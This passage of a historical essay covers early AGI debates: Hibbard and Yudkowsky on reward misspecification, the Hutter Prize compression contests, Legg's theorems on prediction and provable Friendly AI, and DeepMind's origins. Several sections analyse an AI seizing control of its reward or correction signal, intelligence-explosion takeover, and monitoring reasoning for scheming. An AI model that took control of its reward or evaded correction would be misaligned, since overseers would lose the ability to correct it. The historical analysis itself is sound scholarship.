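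In his answer of 15 June 2006, Hibbard made two main points. First, reinforcement learning is a problem that many algorithms might solve, including whatever human brains use, so the failure of one crude neural network proves nothing about the rest. Second, people agree about many classifications, and practically everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face isn't human, so an AI rewarded for classifying things as people do will learn that consensus. Hibbard had already abandoned hard-wired values in 2004 for a design with two layers. One layer keeps learning to recognise people and their happiness, with human agreement as its reward, while the other learns how to act, with the recognised happiness as its reward. He complained that Yudkowsky was still criticising the earlier design.

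Yudkowsky had already applied his objection to the new design, arguing that an AI rewarded for observed agreement could build tiny speakers that chirp their approval. Hibbard's appeal to consensus shows that an AI could learn what people mean by "human" or "happy", but not that it would pursue what they mean rather than the signal that stands for it. His design has an advantage before the AI becomes powerful, because continued learning lets people correct mistakes that a hard-wired system would keep. That advantage disappears if the AI gains control of the correcting signal.

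Hibbard also published a rebuttal, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). He called the smiley-face scenario contradictory because it needs a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to recognise a face. Yet on the same page he described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates an AI's motives from its means of achieving them. If the two are separate, the contradiction disappears, because the part of the system that plans can distinguish smiley faces from people while the part that assigns value still counts the smiley faces. Hibbard's stronger objection was that Yudkowsky had shown a danger in particular designs but treated it as applying to all reinforcement learning.

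Yudkowsky would have needed a precisely defined agent to make a general argument. In his first reply, he told Hibbard that Hutter's was the only AI proposal rigorous enough that its author "should not be able to dodge bullets". He would have liked to use Hutter's agent, AIXI, in the chapter as a mathematically clear case of a similar problem, but introducing it would have taken too much space, and in his experience most AI academics had trouble understanding it. The chapter used the smiley faces instead, which were far easier to picture but also easier to dismiss as a silly mistake that no superintelligence would make. Hibbard used the same theory to support his own approach, listing Legg and Hutter in his rebuttal among the respected researchers who defined intelligence in terms of reinforcement.

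Hibbard later worked with the theory himself. In *Adversarial Sequence Prediction*, he turned prediction into a game between intelligent agents. He adapted a result of Legg's to show that the game becomes an arms race in computing power for agents with enormous resources, and his software experiments suggested the same for agents with modest resources. He considered this relevant to AI ethics. The finding fits his 2003 warning about wealthy organisations, which can afford the most computing power.

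## The text compression contests and their record

In the summer of 2006, while Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about smiley faces, other followers of Hutter's theory were setting up a contest to measure progress in prediction. The idea came from Jim Bowery, who had once put up $1,000 for an amateur rocket launch and had drafted prize legislation for fusion energy. In June 2005 he posted a proposal to comp.compression, an online data compression group, and asked what could go wrong with it. *The C-Prize* (Bowery, 2005) proposed paying anyone who wrote a program that takes no input and prints a large body of text, as long as the program was smaller than the previous best. Bowery reasoned that anyone who can predict what people will say has modelled how they think.

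The winner would get a share of the prize fund equal to the proportion by which the new program was smaller than the old record. If the old record compressed the text by a factor R0 and the new one by R1, that share would be (R1 − R0)/R1. Cutting a 100 MB record to 95 MB would pay 5 per cent of the fund.

Matt Mahoney answered two days later. The year before, he had asked the US National Science Foundation to back almost the same contest with a $50,000 prize, and it had declined. Bowery wanted to use a terabyte of text for the contest, with a separate division for large computers, while Mahoney suggested about a gigabyte. He calculated that someone who hears 150 words a minute for 12 hours a day takes in about 4 GB of text in 20 years, which zip would reduce to about 1 GB. He also thought a huge text would make programmers lazy, because they could count which words occur together instead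 of writing programs that infer it. Bowery then proposed Wikipedia.

Mahoney also told Bowery about AIXI, but overstated the result by saying that the best agent simply bets on the shortest program that fits its history. Bowery had read only the abstract of Hutter's paper. He now believed there was a proof, which a philanthropist could have a mathematician check, and he called AI researchers' 40-year failure to find it one of humanity's greatest losses of potential. Mahoney thought the proof was sound but that people could dispute what it meant. He also thought AI researchers had ignored the theory because it gave them no practical method.

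### How close to ideal is close enough?

Mahoney's main argument for the contest was that a machine that assigned the right probability to every possible text could pass the Turing test. He stated two assumptions, that the judge and the human contestant share the same probabilities and that the judge notices any answer that departs from them. He argued that relaxing either assumption helps the machine, since judges expect people to differ and will miss some odd answers.

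He also pointed to everyday language tasks. "Recognize speech" and "reckon eyes peach" sound nearly identical, so a speech recogniser can choose between them only by estimating which is more likely in English. Programs that translate text or read scanned pages have the same problem.

The argument is about an ideal compressor, and it is hard to say what follows for one that is only very good. Suppose a program uses 0.05 bits per character more than the ideal. A 200-character reply from the human contestant would then give a judge who knew the true probabilities about 10 bits of evidence, on average, that the human wrote it, or odds of about a thousand to one. But no real judge knows those probabilities, so a far worse program might still pass. A compression score therefore doesn't measure how close a machine is to passing. Mahoney said he didn't know whether the benchmark would lead to AI,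 and he distinguished having a good model of language from building something useful with it.

### The rules, and why the decompressor counts

Mahoney opened his Large Text Compression Benchmark, a ranking with no prize money, in May 2006. Hutter put up €50,000 for a related contest, the Hutter Prize, which began that August. Entrants compressed the first 100 million bytes of a Wikipedia snapshot from March 2006. In February 2020 Hutter expanded the text to the first billion bytes and raised the nominal fund to €500,000. Bowery (2020), in *Hutter Prize Goes Big*, called the contest an advance on the Turing test because its scoring is objective, rewards small improvements and comes from a mathematical theory.

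The payment rule is essentially Bowery's. A program that beats the record by x per cent earns x per cent of the fund, if the improvement is at least 1 per cent. Entries must run on a single processor core with less than 10 GB of memory and no graphics processor. The organisers have given both 50 and 100 hours as the time limit. *Rules for the Large Text Compression Benchmark* (Mahoney, 2008) sets no limit on time or memory.

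Both contests add the size of the decompressor to the size of the compressed file. Without this rule, a contestant could submit an empty file and a 1 GB "decompressor" that contains the whole text. Counting the decompressor also makes the total an upper bound on the text's Kolmogorov complexity. On the Hutter Prize's question-and-answer page, Hutter writes the length for a text X and a predictor M as

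```
total bits = log2(1 / P(X|M)) + C(M)
```

The first term is the length of the compressed file when arithmetic coding uses M's probabilities, and C(M) is the number of bits needed to describe M. Hutter argues that the two terms must have equal weight. If a bit in the program counted half as much as a bit in the file, the best strategy would be to store the entire text in the program. If it counted twice as much, the best choice would be something like Solomonoff's universal predictor, which contains nothing specific to the text.

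The prize now counts the size of the compressor too. Otherwise a contestant could work out large tables of words by hand, or on a supercomputer, and submit only the result. Hutter wants the program itself to do the learning, which happens in the compressor.

Mahoney rejected a contest in lossy compression because human judges would have to decide whether the meaning of the text had survived. Lossy compression might seem more natural, since people remember the gist of a text and forget its wording, but he thought it would save little space. If there are a thousand ways to write a sentence, recording which one the author chose takes only about 10 bits.

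### How the winners predict

The winning programs largely descend from Mahoney's PAQ family, which predicts text one bit at a time. Many small predictors each estimate the probability that the next bit is a 1. One might base its estimate on what followed the last two letters earlier in the text, while another uses the last five letters or the previous word. Another finds the most recent long passage that matches the current one and predicts that the text will continue the same way. Mahoney's textbook *Data Compression Explained* (2010) describes this technique, called context mixing.

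A common way to combine the estimates is to turn them into odds, raise each to the power of a weight, and multiply the results. Suppose one predictor gives odds of 9 to 1 that the next bit is a 1, and another gives 3 to 2. With both weights at one half, the combined odds are √9 × √1.5, or about 3.7 to 1, which is a probability of 79 per cent. If the first predictor has been much more reliable, the weights might be 1 and 0.2, which gives a combined probability of 91 per cent.

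The program adjusts the weights after every bit:

```
change in weight = learning rate × (actual bit − predicted probability) × ln(odds)
```

If the bit is a 1, both predictors in the example gain weight, and the first gains more because it gave 1 a higher probability. If the bit is a 0, the first loses more. The decompressor has recovered the same earlier bits, so it can make the same adjustments without a record of them. The cmix program, which recent winners build on, mixes more than 2,000 predictors and adds a neural network.

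Much of the remaining work happens before prediction starts. Programmers replace common words with short codes and put similar articles next to each other, so that what the program has just learned is still useful. Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll describe their 2024 winner in *fx2-cmix*. Its main changes include a new article order, a different way of handling the dictionary and some language processing. Alex Fraser writes in *The Hutter Prize* (2026) that the language processing is simple and includes labelling parts of speech and reducing words to their stems.

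### The records

The Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge* lists the sizes below, which include the programs. The last column is calculated from these sizes, counting each byte as one character.

| Text | Date | Author and program | Total bytes | Bits per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MB | March 2006 (before the prize) | Matt Mahoney, paq8f | 18,324,887 | 1.47 |
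| 100 MB | September 2006 | Alexander Rhatushnyak, paq8hp5 | 17,073,018 | 1.37 |
| 100 MB | May 2007 | Alexander Rhatushnyak, paq8hp12 | 16,481,655 | 1.32 |
| 100 MB | May 2009 | Alexander Rhatushnyak, decomp8 | 15,949,688 | 1.28 |
| 100 MB | November 2017 | Alexander Rhatushnyak, phda9 | 15,284,944 | 1.22 |
| 1 GB | July 2019 (before the larger prize) | Alexander Rhatushnyak, phda9 | 116,673,681 | 0.93 |
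| 1 GB | May 2021 | Artemiy Margaritov, starlit | 115,352,938 | 0.92 |
| 1 GB | July 2023 | Saurabh Kumar, fast cmix | 114,156,155 | 0.91 |
| 1 GB | February 2024 | Kaido Orav, fx-cmix | 112,578,322 | 0.90 |
| 1 GB | September 2024 | Kaido Orav and Byron Knoll, fx2-cmix | 110,793,128 | 0.89 |

Rhatushnyak won all four awards for the smaller file. When he started he had no suitable computer, so he cycled about 8 km to a friend's house to test his code. Nobody beat the starting record for the larger file for nearly a year, so from January 2021 Hutter relaxed the target by 5,000 bytes a day until Margaritov won. The record for that file fell by about 5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, close to the 1 per cent a year that Hutter considered the most he could realistically expect. Hutter's awards up to 2024 total less than €38,000.

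At the end of April 2026, the September 2024 entry was still the latest winner listed on the prize's website, and a challenger needed a total size below 109,685,197 bytes. Programmers were still preparing entries, including *cmix-obias*, which builds on Ibrahim Marcouch's cmix-lex. Its developers give no total size and mention no award in their description.

Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* has moved faster, since its entrants can use any hardware available to the public. In May 2026 the leader was nncp, which predicts with a neural network, at 107,261,318 bytes. Tommy He (2026), the developer of tufazip, reports in *tufazip* that this compressor, also a neural network, entered in second place in September with 105,388,353 bytes. According to Downing (2026), in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB with self-learning AI transformer*, a dozen hybrid compressors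 could beat that score by 21 November, but none relied on a neural network alone. In its present form, tufazip couldn't win the Hutter Prize, because it needs two Nvidia B200 graphics processors and about a week to compress or decompress the file.

### Have the programs overtaken people?

The 2024 prize winner compresses the text to 0.89 bits per character, and tufazip compresses it to 0.84. Mahoney estimates from Shannon's guessing game that people can predict text at about 1 bit per character. In 2006 he wrote that no program had reached that level, and that a program that compressed this text as well as people can predict it would have solved the problem of building a language model. The later scores do not show that the winners have solved that problem.

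The human figure is very uncertain. Shannon knew only how many guesses people needed for each letter, and many different sets of probabilities could produce the same guesses. For the 1 GB file, his range of 0.6 to 1.3 bits per letter is equivalent to a compressed size of 75 MB to about 163 MB. The winning entries are far smaller than the upper figure, but the 2024 record would have to shrink by another third to reach the lower one. Later researchers had people bet on the next letter instead and found that English carries at most 1.3 bits per letter. Mahoney suspects this is too high, because people overrate unlikely events, as they do when buying lottery tickets.

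The texts are different too. Shannon's had only 27 symbols, the 26 letters in a single case and the space. Mahoney estimates that capitals and punctuation add about 0.25 bits per character, which would make the human target easier to beat. About a quarter of the Wikipedia file is tables, links and formatting code rather than ordinary prose, and much of that material is easy to predict.

File size also has a large effect. These programs start with little knowledge of English and learn as they go, so their average improves on longer texts. On Mahoney's benchmark, cmix uses about 1.17 bits per character for the first 100 MB of Wikipedia and 0.86 for the full gigabyte. It uses about 1.6 for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, which is about 150 KB. Changing the text can therefore matter more than 11 years of prize-winning improvements, which saved about a quarter of a bit per character on the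 100 MB file. Mahoney noted in 2006 that nobody had measured how well people predict the contest text, which a fair test would require.

### What are the winners learning?

Fraser, who works at the Technical University of Munich, doubts that a better score means a more intelligent program. Wikipedia articles are fairly predictable, and winning programs often exploit their formatting and conventions. A deeper model of meaning, such as one that follows how an argument is organised, would make the program larger and might not save as many bits as it adds. Nobody knows whether the winners are learning grammar, meaning or just layout. Fraser also thinks it must be possible to tune a program so heavily to this one file that its skill doesn't carry over to other text. He doesn't suspect PAQ8 of this, but thinks more recent entries probably are overfitted.

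Hutter's defence begins with an excerpt from a Wikipedia article about HTML, with 12 words removed. Simple pattern matching recovers a few of them, such as a name that appeared earlier. Others require grammar, and one requires counting the items in a list to see that the missing word is "two". A program that understands more of the text can therefore compress the text further. Hutter expects the main gains to come from programs that learn such rules from the text, since writing thousands of them by hand is impractical. He expects those programs to compress other texts well too. Mahoney made a similar prediction in 2006, citing the Cyc project, which had spent 22 years entering common knowledge by hand.

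The example shows that understanding would help, but not that the winning programs understand the text, because a contestant can also gain 1 per cent by finding a better order for the articles. Most of the reduction from 1 GB to about 110 MB probably comes from methods that work on other English text, while the last few per cent, which determine who wins money, may depend much more on this file. The organisers could check this by running each winning program on Wikipedia articles outside the file, but the contest doesn't score that. Mahoney's benchmark also accepts programs that can compress only its test file.

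### The price of a large model

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, admires how the size rule stops cheating but argues that it made the contest irrelevant. In *Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, he calculates that a model 1 TB larger than its rival, and better by 0.01 bits per byte, would have to compress about 800 TB of text to make up for its extra size. The contest text is only 1 GB. The record entry totals about 110 MB, so a stored network larger than that would lose even if it predicted every letter perfectly. At 16 bits per parameter, the limit is about 55 million parameters, while GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion.

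Hutter answers that contestants don't have to store a trained network. They can submit the short program that trains it, and the network then learns from the text while compressing it. The decompressor repeats the same training as it recovers the text. Tufazip does this with 163 million parameters. Storing them would take about three times as much space as its entire score. Tufazip includes only a 4.33 MB pre-trained starting point.

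The Hutter Prize excludes large networks mainly through its limits on hardware and time, since the size rule doesn't exclude them by itself. Hutter acknowledges that the large networks that do well under the size rule are too slow to qualify. He defends the limits by saying he wants to reward ideas instead of spending. He also says that graphics processors favour methods that happen to suit them, and that many talented people can't afford expensive machines, as Rhatushnyak's bicycle trips showed.

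Even with unlimited hardware, though, a network that learns almost everything from 1 GB of text lacks the main source of modern language models' ability, which is training on vastly more text. In this respect, Bowery's first idea looks better than the contest he got. On a terabyte of text, an improvement of only 0.1 bits per byte would save 12.5 GB, enough to offset a stored model of that size. Mahoney had good practical reasons for choosing a smaller file in 2005, when few people could have processed a terabyte. But he also expected more text to lead to cruder programs, which turned out to be wrong for language models.

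Gwern finds that the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI after 20 years, apart from researchers using the two Wikipedia files as convenient tests. Hutter sees machine learning slowly converging on his measure, because researchers commonly judge language models by perplexity, which can be calculated directly from compressed length. The contest had little to do with that, since Mahoney described perplexity in his 2006 rationale as already the most widely used measure of a language model's quality.

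Gwern would replace the fixed file with future Wikipedia edits. Contestants would submit a model, and the organisers would freeze it and score it on how well it predicted the next month's edits with a fixed amount of computing. All contestants would receive the current champion's predictions and earn credit only for improving on them. Contestants could not memorise the answers in advance, so the contest would not need to penalise large models. Hutter's contest rewards learning a lot from a little text with a short program, which is closer to Solomonoff's theory. Gwern's would also reward whatever a company's model had already learned from the rest of the internet, which is closer to how companies have built successful AI.

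### Silence about goals

The organisers saw the contest as a step towards human-level AI or beyond, but they wrote almost nothing in its main documents about what goals such a machine would have or how anyone would control it. In the 2005 discussion, neither Bowery nor Mahoney asked what would happen after computers became smarter than people. Bowery hoped for machines that would beat people by a wide margin, because "we desperately need all the help we can get". Mahoney asked how people would know when computers had become smarter than humans, and Bowery guessed that they would know when the computers compressed better.

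Bowery came closest to a question about values when he worried about Wikipedia's biases. He wanted to include the full edit history, so that an AI could learn how different points of view shape an article and consider who was making a claim. Mahoney thought the near-identical versions of each article would add little, and the contest used only the current text.

Bowery's 2006 announcement of the prize, *The Hutter Prize for Lossless Compression of Human Knowledge*, described Hutter's ideal agent as one that maximises its total reward, but didn't mention who would choose the reward. Hutter's long question-and-answer page has no question about safety. The closest he comes is listing "robophobia" among the reasons people keep denying that human-level AI is possible. He writes that he would be thrilled if an algorithm from the contest, given a thousand times the computing power, solved the whole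 problem of general AI. He also requires winners to publish their source code, even if it is revolutionary, so that others can build on it.

Hutter knew that agents might manipulate the people who reward them, but the contest gave him little reason to bring this up, because a compressor pursues no reward. The publication rule still matters for safety, because if an entry had contained the missing half of an AIXI-like agent, anyone could have downloaded it and added a goal. Yudkowsky had warned on the mailing lists about people producing a powerful AI without understanding it, and the contest's rules did not address that.

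## Shane Legg on the limits of prediction and of proof, 2006 to 2010

Hutter's student Shane Legg wrote about the goals of very capable machines, which the organisers of the compression contests had not done. He followed the Singularity Institute's work and argued with Yudkowsky in public. In 2003, Goertzel described him on the AGI list as expecting a lot from mathematical theory. In 2006, Legg proved that mathematics could give only limited help in building an extremely powerful predictor.

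The main drawback of Solomonoff induction is that no computer can carry it out. Some researchers hoped it could still guide them to a practical method of similar power. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) asked whether a computable method could be both simple and close to universal.

### Why powerful predictors must be complex

In Legg's paper, a predictor is a program that reads the first bits of an endless sequence and guesses the next one. It can use as much time and memory as it needs. It learns a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong, even if nobody can tell when it has reached that point.

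Some very complex sequences are easy to learn in this sense. A program that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that ends in an endless run of zeros, even if a million random bits come first. But no program learns every computable sequence. For any predictor p, there is a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of p's guess. If p first guesses 0, the sequence begins with 1. If p is then given that 1 and guesses 1, the next bit is 0. p guesses every bit wrong, yet the sequence is computable because p is. The program that generates it is only slightly longer than p, since it runs p and flips each guess.

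A predictor that gives probabilities has the same problem, because the next bit can always be the one it rates less likely. Its guesses are then no better than coin flips. Solomonoff's predictor avoids this only because it is incomputable, so no program can run it and output the opposite of each guess. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) makes the related argument that no computable approximation behaves the same way in the long run.

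Suppose that p learns every sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of at most n bits. The sequence that p fails to learn must then have a complexity of more than n bits, but it is at most slightly more complex than p. So p must have a complexity of at least about n bits. For example, a predictor that learns every sequence with a complexity of up to 10,000 bits needs a program of at least about 10,000 bits.

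Legg also showed that predictors of about this size exist. His example runs every program of up to n bits in parallel and follows the first one whose output matches the data so far. It is hard to know how long to wait for the next bit, because some programs stop producing output and others are just slow. Legg solved this by building in h, the number of programs of up to n bits that produce output forever. Once h programs have produced the next bit, the predictor can stop waiting. Storing h takes up most of the predictor's length, about 1,021 bits for n = 1,000.

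This proves that a suitable predictor exists but doesn't show how to find it, because no general method can calculate h. Legg's last theorem shows that for large enough n, no particular program can be proved to learn every sequence up to complexity n. If such a proof existed, a computer could search through all possible proofs in order, stop at the first one that establishes this for some program, and print that program. The search program would be short, because it needs only the rules of proof, which have a fixed length, and the number n, which takes about 20 bits even if n is a million. A short program would then have produced the predictor, which contradicts the earlier result that such a predictor has a complexity of about n.

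The argument resembles Mahoney's proof that no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Legg estimated that, for reasonable choices of proof system and reference machine, the limit would be around n = 1,000. He concluded that work on very general prediction methods would eventually have to become mainly experimental.

### What limits on computing time change

Legg showed that the difficulty comes entirely from sequences that are extremely slow to compute. One short predictor learns every sequence for which some program can produce the nth bit in fewer than 2^n steps once n is large enough. After seeing n bits, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, keeps those that match the data, and uses the first of these to predict the next bit. It eventually settles on a correct program. A much looser limit, such as 2^(2^n) steps, works too.

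Hibbard pointed out that Legg's short predictor can learn any sequence that the universe could generate. The physicist Seth Lloyd had estimated that the universe has performed at most 10^120 elementary operations in its history, and 2^n is larger than that once n passes 400. But the predictor could never run, because at n = 400 it would need about 10^241 steps for a single guess. Hibbard concluded that nobody knew whether an efficient predictor could learn the same sequences.

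This weakens Legg's conclusion about mathematics. He had just used mathematics to find a simple predictor and prove that it was powerful enough for every sequence anyone could encounter. His theorem about proof applies only to predictors that must also handle sequences that would take far too long for anything in the physical world to produce.

Limiting the predictor's time as well makes the problem hard again. If a predictor is fast, the sequence made by flipping each of its guesses is also fast to compute, because flipping a bit takes almost no time. Every practical predictor therefore fails on some sequence that takes about as much computation to produce as its own guesses. Legg thought the way forward was to restrict both the predictor and the sequence and to study how quickly the predictor learns, which he expected to be much harder to analyse.

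### Could anyone prove an AI friendly?

Legg extended his results to agents because an agent has to predict which actions will bring reward. Very powerful computable agents must then be complex too, and we cannot discover them through mathematics alone. In September 2006 he published the blog post *Unprovability of Friendly AI*, and a debate with Yudkowsky followed.

According to Hibbard's summary, Legg gave a proof that nobody can prove what an AI will be able to achieve in the physical world. Yudkowsky replied that he was only trying to prove that an AI would keep its friendly intentions as it changed itself. Hibbard objected that intentions need a physical form, so proving that an AI's intentions will stay within some limit requires proving that the AI can keep part of the physical world within that limit. If Legg was right, Yudkowsky's narrower aim was therefore impossible too.

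Legg's theorem is about a program's ability to learn, so it doesn't rule out proofs about the program's other properties, including the kind of proof Yudkowsky wanted. For example, suppose a program runs an unknown predictor, prints its first hundred guesses and then stops. It's easy to prove that this program will never print another guess, even if nobody can prove how good the guesses are. It's far harder to prove that an AI will keep its goals, but that is also a claim about how the program works rather than how much it can achieve. Yudkowsky also thought that an AI able to rewrite its goals would have no motive to do so, just as he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder.

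Hibbard's objection applies to every proof about software, because such a proof assumes that the chips run the program correctly, and chips can fail. Yudkowsky (2005) had already stated that assumption in *Technical definitions of FAI*, where he wanted an assurance of friendliness given the starting code, the starting data and chips that behaved as their designer described. A proof of this kind is conditional, but engineers can test the conditions separately. The objection is stronger over the indefinite future that Yudkowsky had in mind. An AI that keeps improving itself will eventually design and build new hardware, and whether its goals survive will then depend on whether it can make that hardware work in the physical world.

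Yudkowsky's reply was also narrower than the aim he stated in 2005, which was a model of the AI that assigned nearly all probability to friendly outcomes. An AI whose intentions never change can still cause a disaster by mistake. Its programmers can also give it the wrong goal, as in the smiley-face example, and a proof of stable intentions would then guarantee that it keeps that goal.

Yudkowsky was right that Legg's result did not rule out a proof about intentions, but such a proof would have fallen far short of establishing safety. A later LessWrong post, *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, adds that the proof might contain an error, and notes that Yudkowsky himself wrote a great deal about treating mathematical claims as uncertain.

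Yudkowsky wanted a proof because he didn't trust experiments to reveal an AI's values. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), he repeated that testing could not guarantee that programmers had passed on the values they intended. Ben Goertzel later complained that he had not found a clear logical argument for the institute's view that an advanced AI without a provably friendly design would probably lead to disaster. The institute was still far from such a design in February 2011, when the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) interviewed its representatives. They said they were laying theoretical groundwork, and that one of the main questions was how a system could keep rewriting its own code without changing its overall goal.

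### Predictors against evaders

Hibbard thought Legg's work on prediction pointed to a different danger. People often have to predict opponents who are watching them and want them to be wrong. In each round of Hibbard's prediction game, a predictor and an evader each choose a bit, basing the choice on the other's past choices. The predictor wins if the bits match; otherwise the evader wins.

His proof that the game becomes an arms race in computing power builds on Legg's result about time limits. For any limit on computing time, there is a predictor that eventually wins every round against every evader within that limit. It simulates every possible evader, keeps those that match the game so far, and copies the next move of the first one left on its list. Flipping this predictor's output gives an evader that eventually beats every predictor within the limit. The side with enough computing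 power to simulate all its possible opponents therefore wins. A player that chooses truly at random still wins half the rounds, but one that uses an ordinary random-number program will lose to an opponent with enough computing power to work out how the program behaves.

The proof requires an enormous advantage, so Hibbard also ran experiments with simple programs that recorded their opponent's past behaviour in a table. The size of a player's table represented its computing power, and grew when the player won and shrank when the player lost. Over a broad range of settings, one player eventually took all the computing power and kept it. More frequent random moves made the game stable.

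Hibbard saw versions of this game in financial markets, economic competition, politics and war. He worried that AI would give control to a small group of people, rather than take control away from humanity. In the slides for the paper, he described the conflict as "an elite vs the mass" and warned that the market would not need most people as workers or soldiers. He suggested that this kind of arms race could explain why incomes had become more unequal since the start of the information economy.

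The experiments are weak evidence for that. Hibbard's rules gave computing power to the winner of each round, so an early lead made later wins more likely. Real economies sometimes work this way, but they also have taxes, competition law and rivals who copy each other. Hibbard did not test his explanation against data on incomes. His general concern doesn't depend on the experiments, because a proof that an AI will keep its owner's goals doesn't protect people whose interests the owner ignores.

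### Measuring intelligence by reward

Legg's other main contribution was a definition of intelligence, which he developed with Hutter. In his 2008 thesis Legg began with an informal version, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The formal version gives an agent π the score

```
Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)
```

The sum covers every computable environment μ that pays a total reward of at most 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is μ's Kolmogorov complexity. An environment that takes 10 more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. AIXI, with a small change to how it treats future rewards, gets the highest possible score by construction.

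The compression view provides the weights in this formula, but the agent's score depends on how it acts. In one of Legg's examples, an agent in a playground can rest at the bottom of a slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a larger one. Over two steps, climbing and sliding yields more than five times the reward of resting. An agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs. It could model the playground perfectly, and so compress everything that happens there, but still score badly because it doesn't plan.

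IBM's chess computer Deep Blue scores lower than a program that can only learn to predict endless zeros or endless ones, because those two environments are much simpler than chess and so get larger weights. Legg admitted that this was counterintuitive, but thought it happened only with very specialised machines. He was unsure how well people would score, because evolution has adapted the brain to particular kinds of information. The choice of reference machine can also change which of two agents ranks higher. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, so Legg proposed estimating it by testing agents in a large random sample of environments.

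Goals enter the measure only through the rewards. An agent with a very high score would pursue almost any goal well, including one that harms people. Some critics objected that an agent unable to choose its own goals isn't really intelligent. Legg replied that this inability was probably a good thing in machines, because "we want to be the ones defining what the machine's primary objective is". He also doubted that people are very different. He suggested, without trying to defend the idea, that someone's choice to become a scientist or a rock star could serve a fixed biological drive for status.

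Legg's reply depends on the reward signal staying under human control. He considered what would happen if it didn't while answering a different objection, that the physical universe does not provide rewards. He wrote that if the agent had complete control over its rewards, the framework would become meaningless, because a perfect agent could give itself the maximum reward all the time. He compared this to a person taking the "perfect" drug, much as Wei Dai had in 2002 compared reward without achievement to drug abuse. He thought a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that observes the environment and rewards the agent, but he left the goal system inside the environment for simplicity.

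Putting the goal system inside the environment doesn't change the formula, but it matters for safety. The agent's actions affect the environment, so the agent might be able to change the goal system. Legg treated this as a problem for the definition and did not discuss what a very capable agent might do to gain control of its reward.

### Is it wise to build such machines?

Legg discussed the dangers more directly in the last section of the thesis. He didn't know whether any approach to machine intelligence would succeed, but he thought it far from obvious that they would all fail. He was sure that once someone demonstrated a machine with true general intelligence, a much larger and more powerful one would soon follow. He quoted the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, which would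 lead to an "intelligence explosion".

Legg wrote that humans dominate the earth through their intelligence, so it is hard to imagine what would happen if machines greatly surpassed it. He thought even a small chance of this in the foreseeable future was reason enough to prepare. He didn't expect good answers quickly, since people had taken centuries to debate principles that now seem obvious, such as racial equality. If researchers waited until such machines seemed very likely to arrive soon, they would have too little time. He thought a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, but that power was neither good nor evil and could also bring great prosperity.

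Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the leading organisation for the safe development of powerful AI, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute listed a paper by Hutter among its core readings. Nick Hay, a doctoral student with links to the institute, was studying whether the theory of AIXI could help researchers assess the safety of intelligent machines.

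A few pages earlier, Legg had considered evolving intelligent programs, using a practical version of his intelligence measure to select which ones survived. He suggested that people around the world could donate computing time to the search. This process would favour any program that was good at getting reward, and nothing in the measure would make its goals safe. The thesis does not connect this proposal with its closing warning.

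The Singularity Institute supported this line of research despite its disagreements with Legg. He received a $10,000 award in the institute's name, and its *Research Areas* (2011) listed a mathematical theory of general intelligence first among its areas of research. *Research Areas* credited Hutter, Schmidhuber and Legg with important work on the theory, but said that nobody had yet connected this work with practical designs.

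### The Halloween talk

On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk at Birkbeck College in London. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes his last slide. Legg assumed that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform a thousand trillion operations a second, researchers would have powerful algorithms for deep belief networks (a type of neural network), and neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Many groups would then be working on AI modelled on the brain, and the most promising would get access to supercomputers a thousand times faster than the desktops. A nearly human-level program might suddenly become superintelligent on one of these machines, with unpredictable results. Legg added that there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI.

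Legg's prediction about Friendly AI has held up better than his timetable. In September 2026 he still gave a 50 per cent chance of a minimal form of AGI by 2028, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report. He rejected claims by OpenAI's president and Nvidia's chief executive that AGI had already arrived. He also said that AI was advancing very quickly and its abilities must not get ahead of safety measures. That month the DeepMind Institute, which Legg helps to lead, published an essay by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan on reading an AI's written reasoning to check for scheming and deception. Such checks fall far short of the guarantee that Yudkowsky wanted in 2006.

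### From the institute's critic to DeepMind

The LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* quotes Legg's 2009 argument about what the Singularity Institute should do. He had the impression that the institute considered AI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aiming at a provably correct design, could produce something safe. Legg thought that betting on "a highly constrained horse" would almost certainly fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, supporting several promising teams and dropping those that made no progress. The parent organisation would develop general safety ideas in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, it would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

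Legg's plan fits his view that powerful methods would have to come from experiments, but it is hard to reconcile with the Halloween scenario. The plan depends on having enough time between serious progress and danger to make the design safe, and there may be very little if a program can become superintelligent soon after moving to a faster computer. The weakness of the institute's plan was that another group could finish first while the institute was still looking for a proof.

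Legg met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games programmer, at University College London in 2009, and they helped found DeepMind in 2010. According to a *Book Review* in the newsletter Millicosm of *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby's (2026) history of the company, the two went to America to raise money, and Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit. There Legg introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Peter Thiel. Thiel, who already knew the institute's circle and had spoken at its 2007 conference, invested in DeepMind.

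These introductions show that the Friendly AI movement helped DeepMind find its first funding, but not that safety was the reason for founding it. It is reasonable to infer that safety motivated Legg, since he had written about the dangers in 2008 and spoken about them in 2009. The inference is much weaker for Thiel. Another *Book review*, on LessWrong, says Thiel was comfortable investing partly because the company was a clearly contrarian bet.

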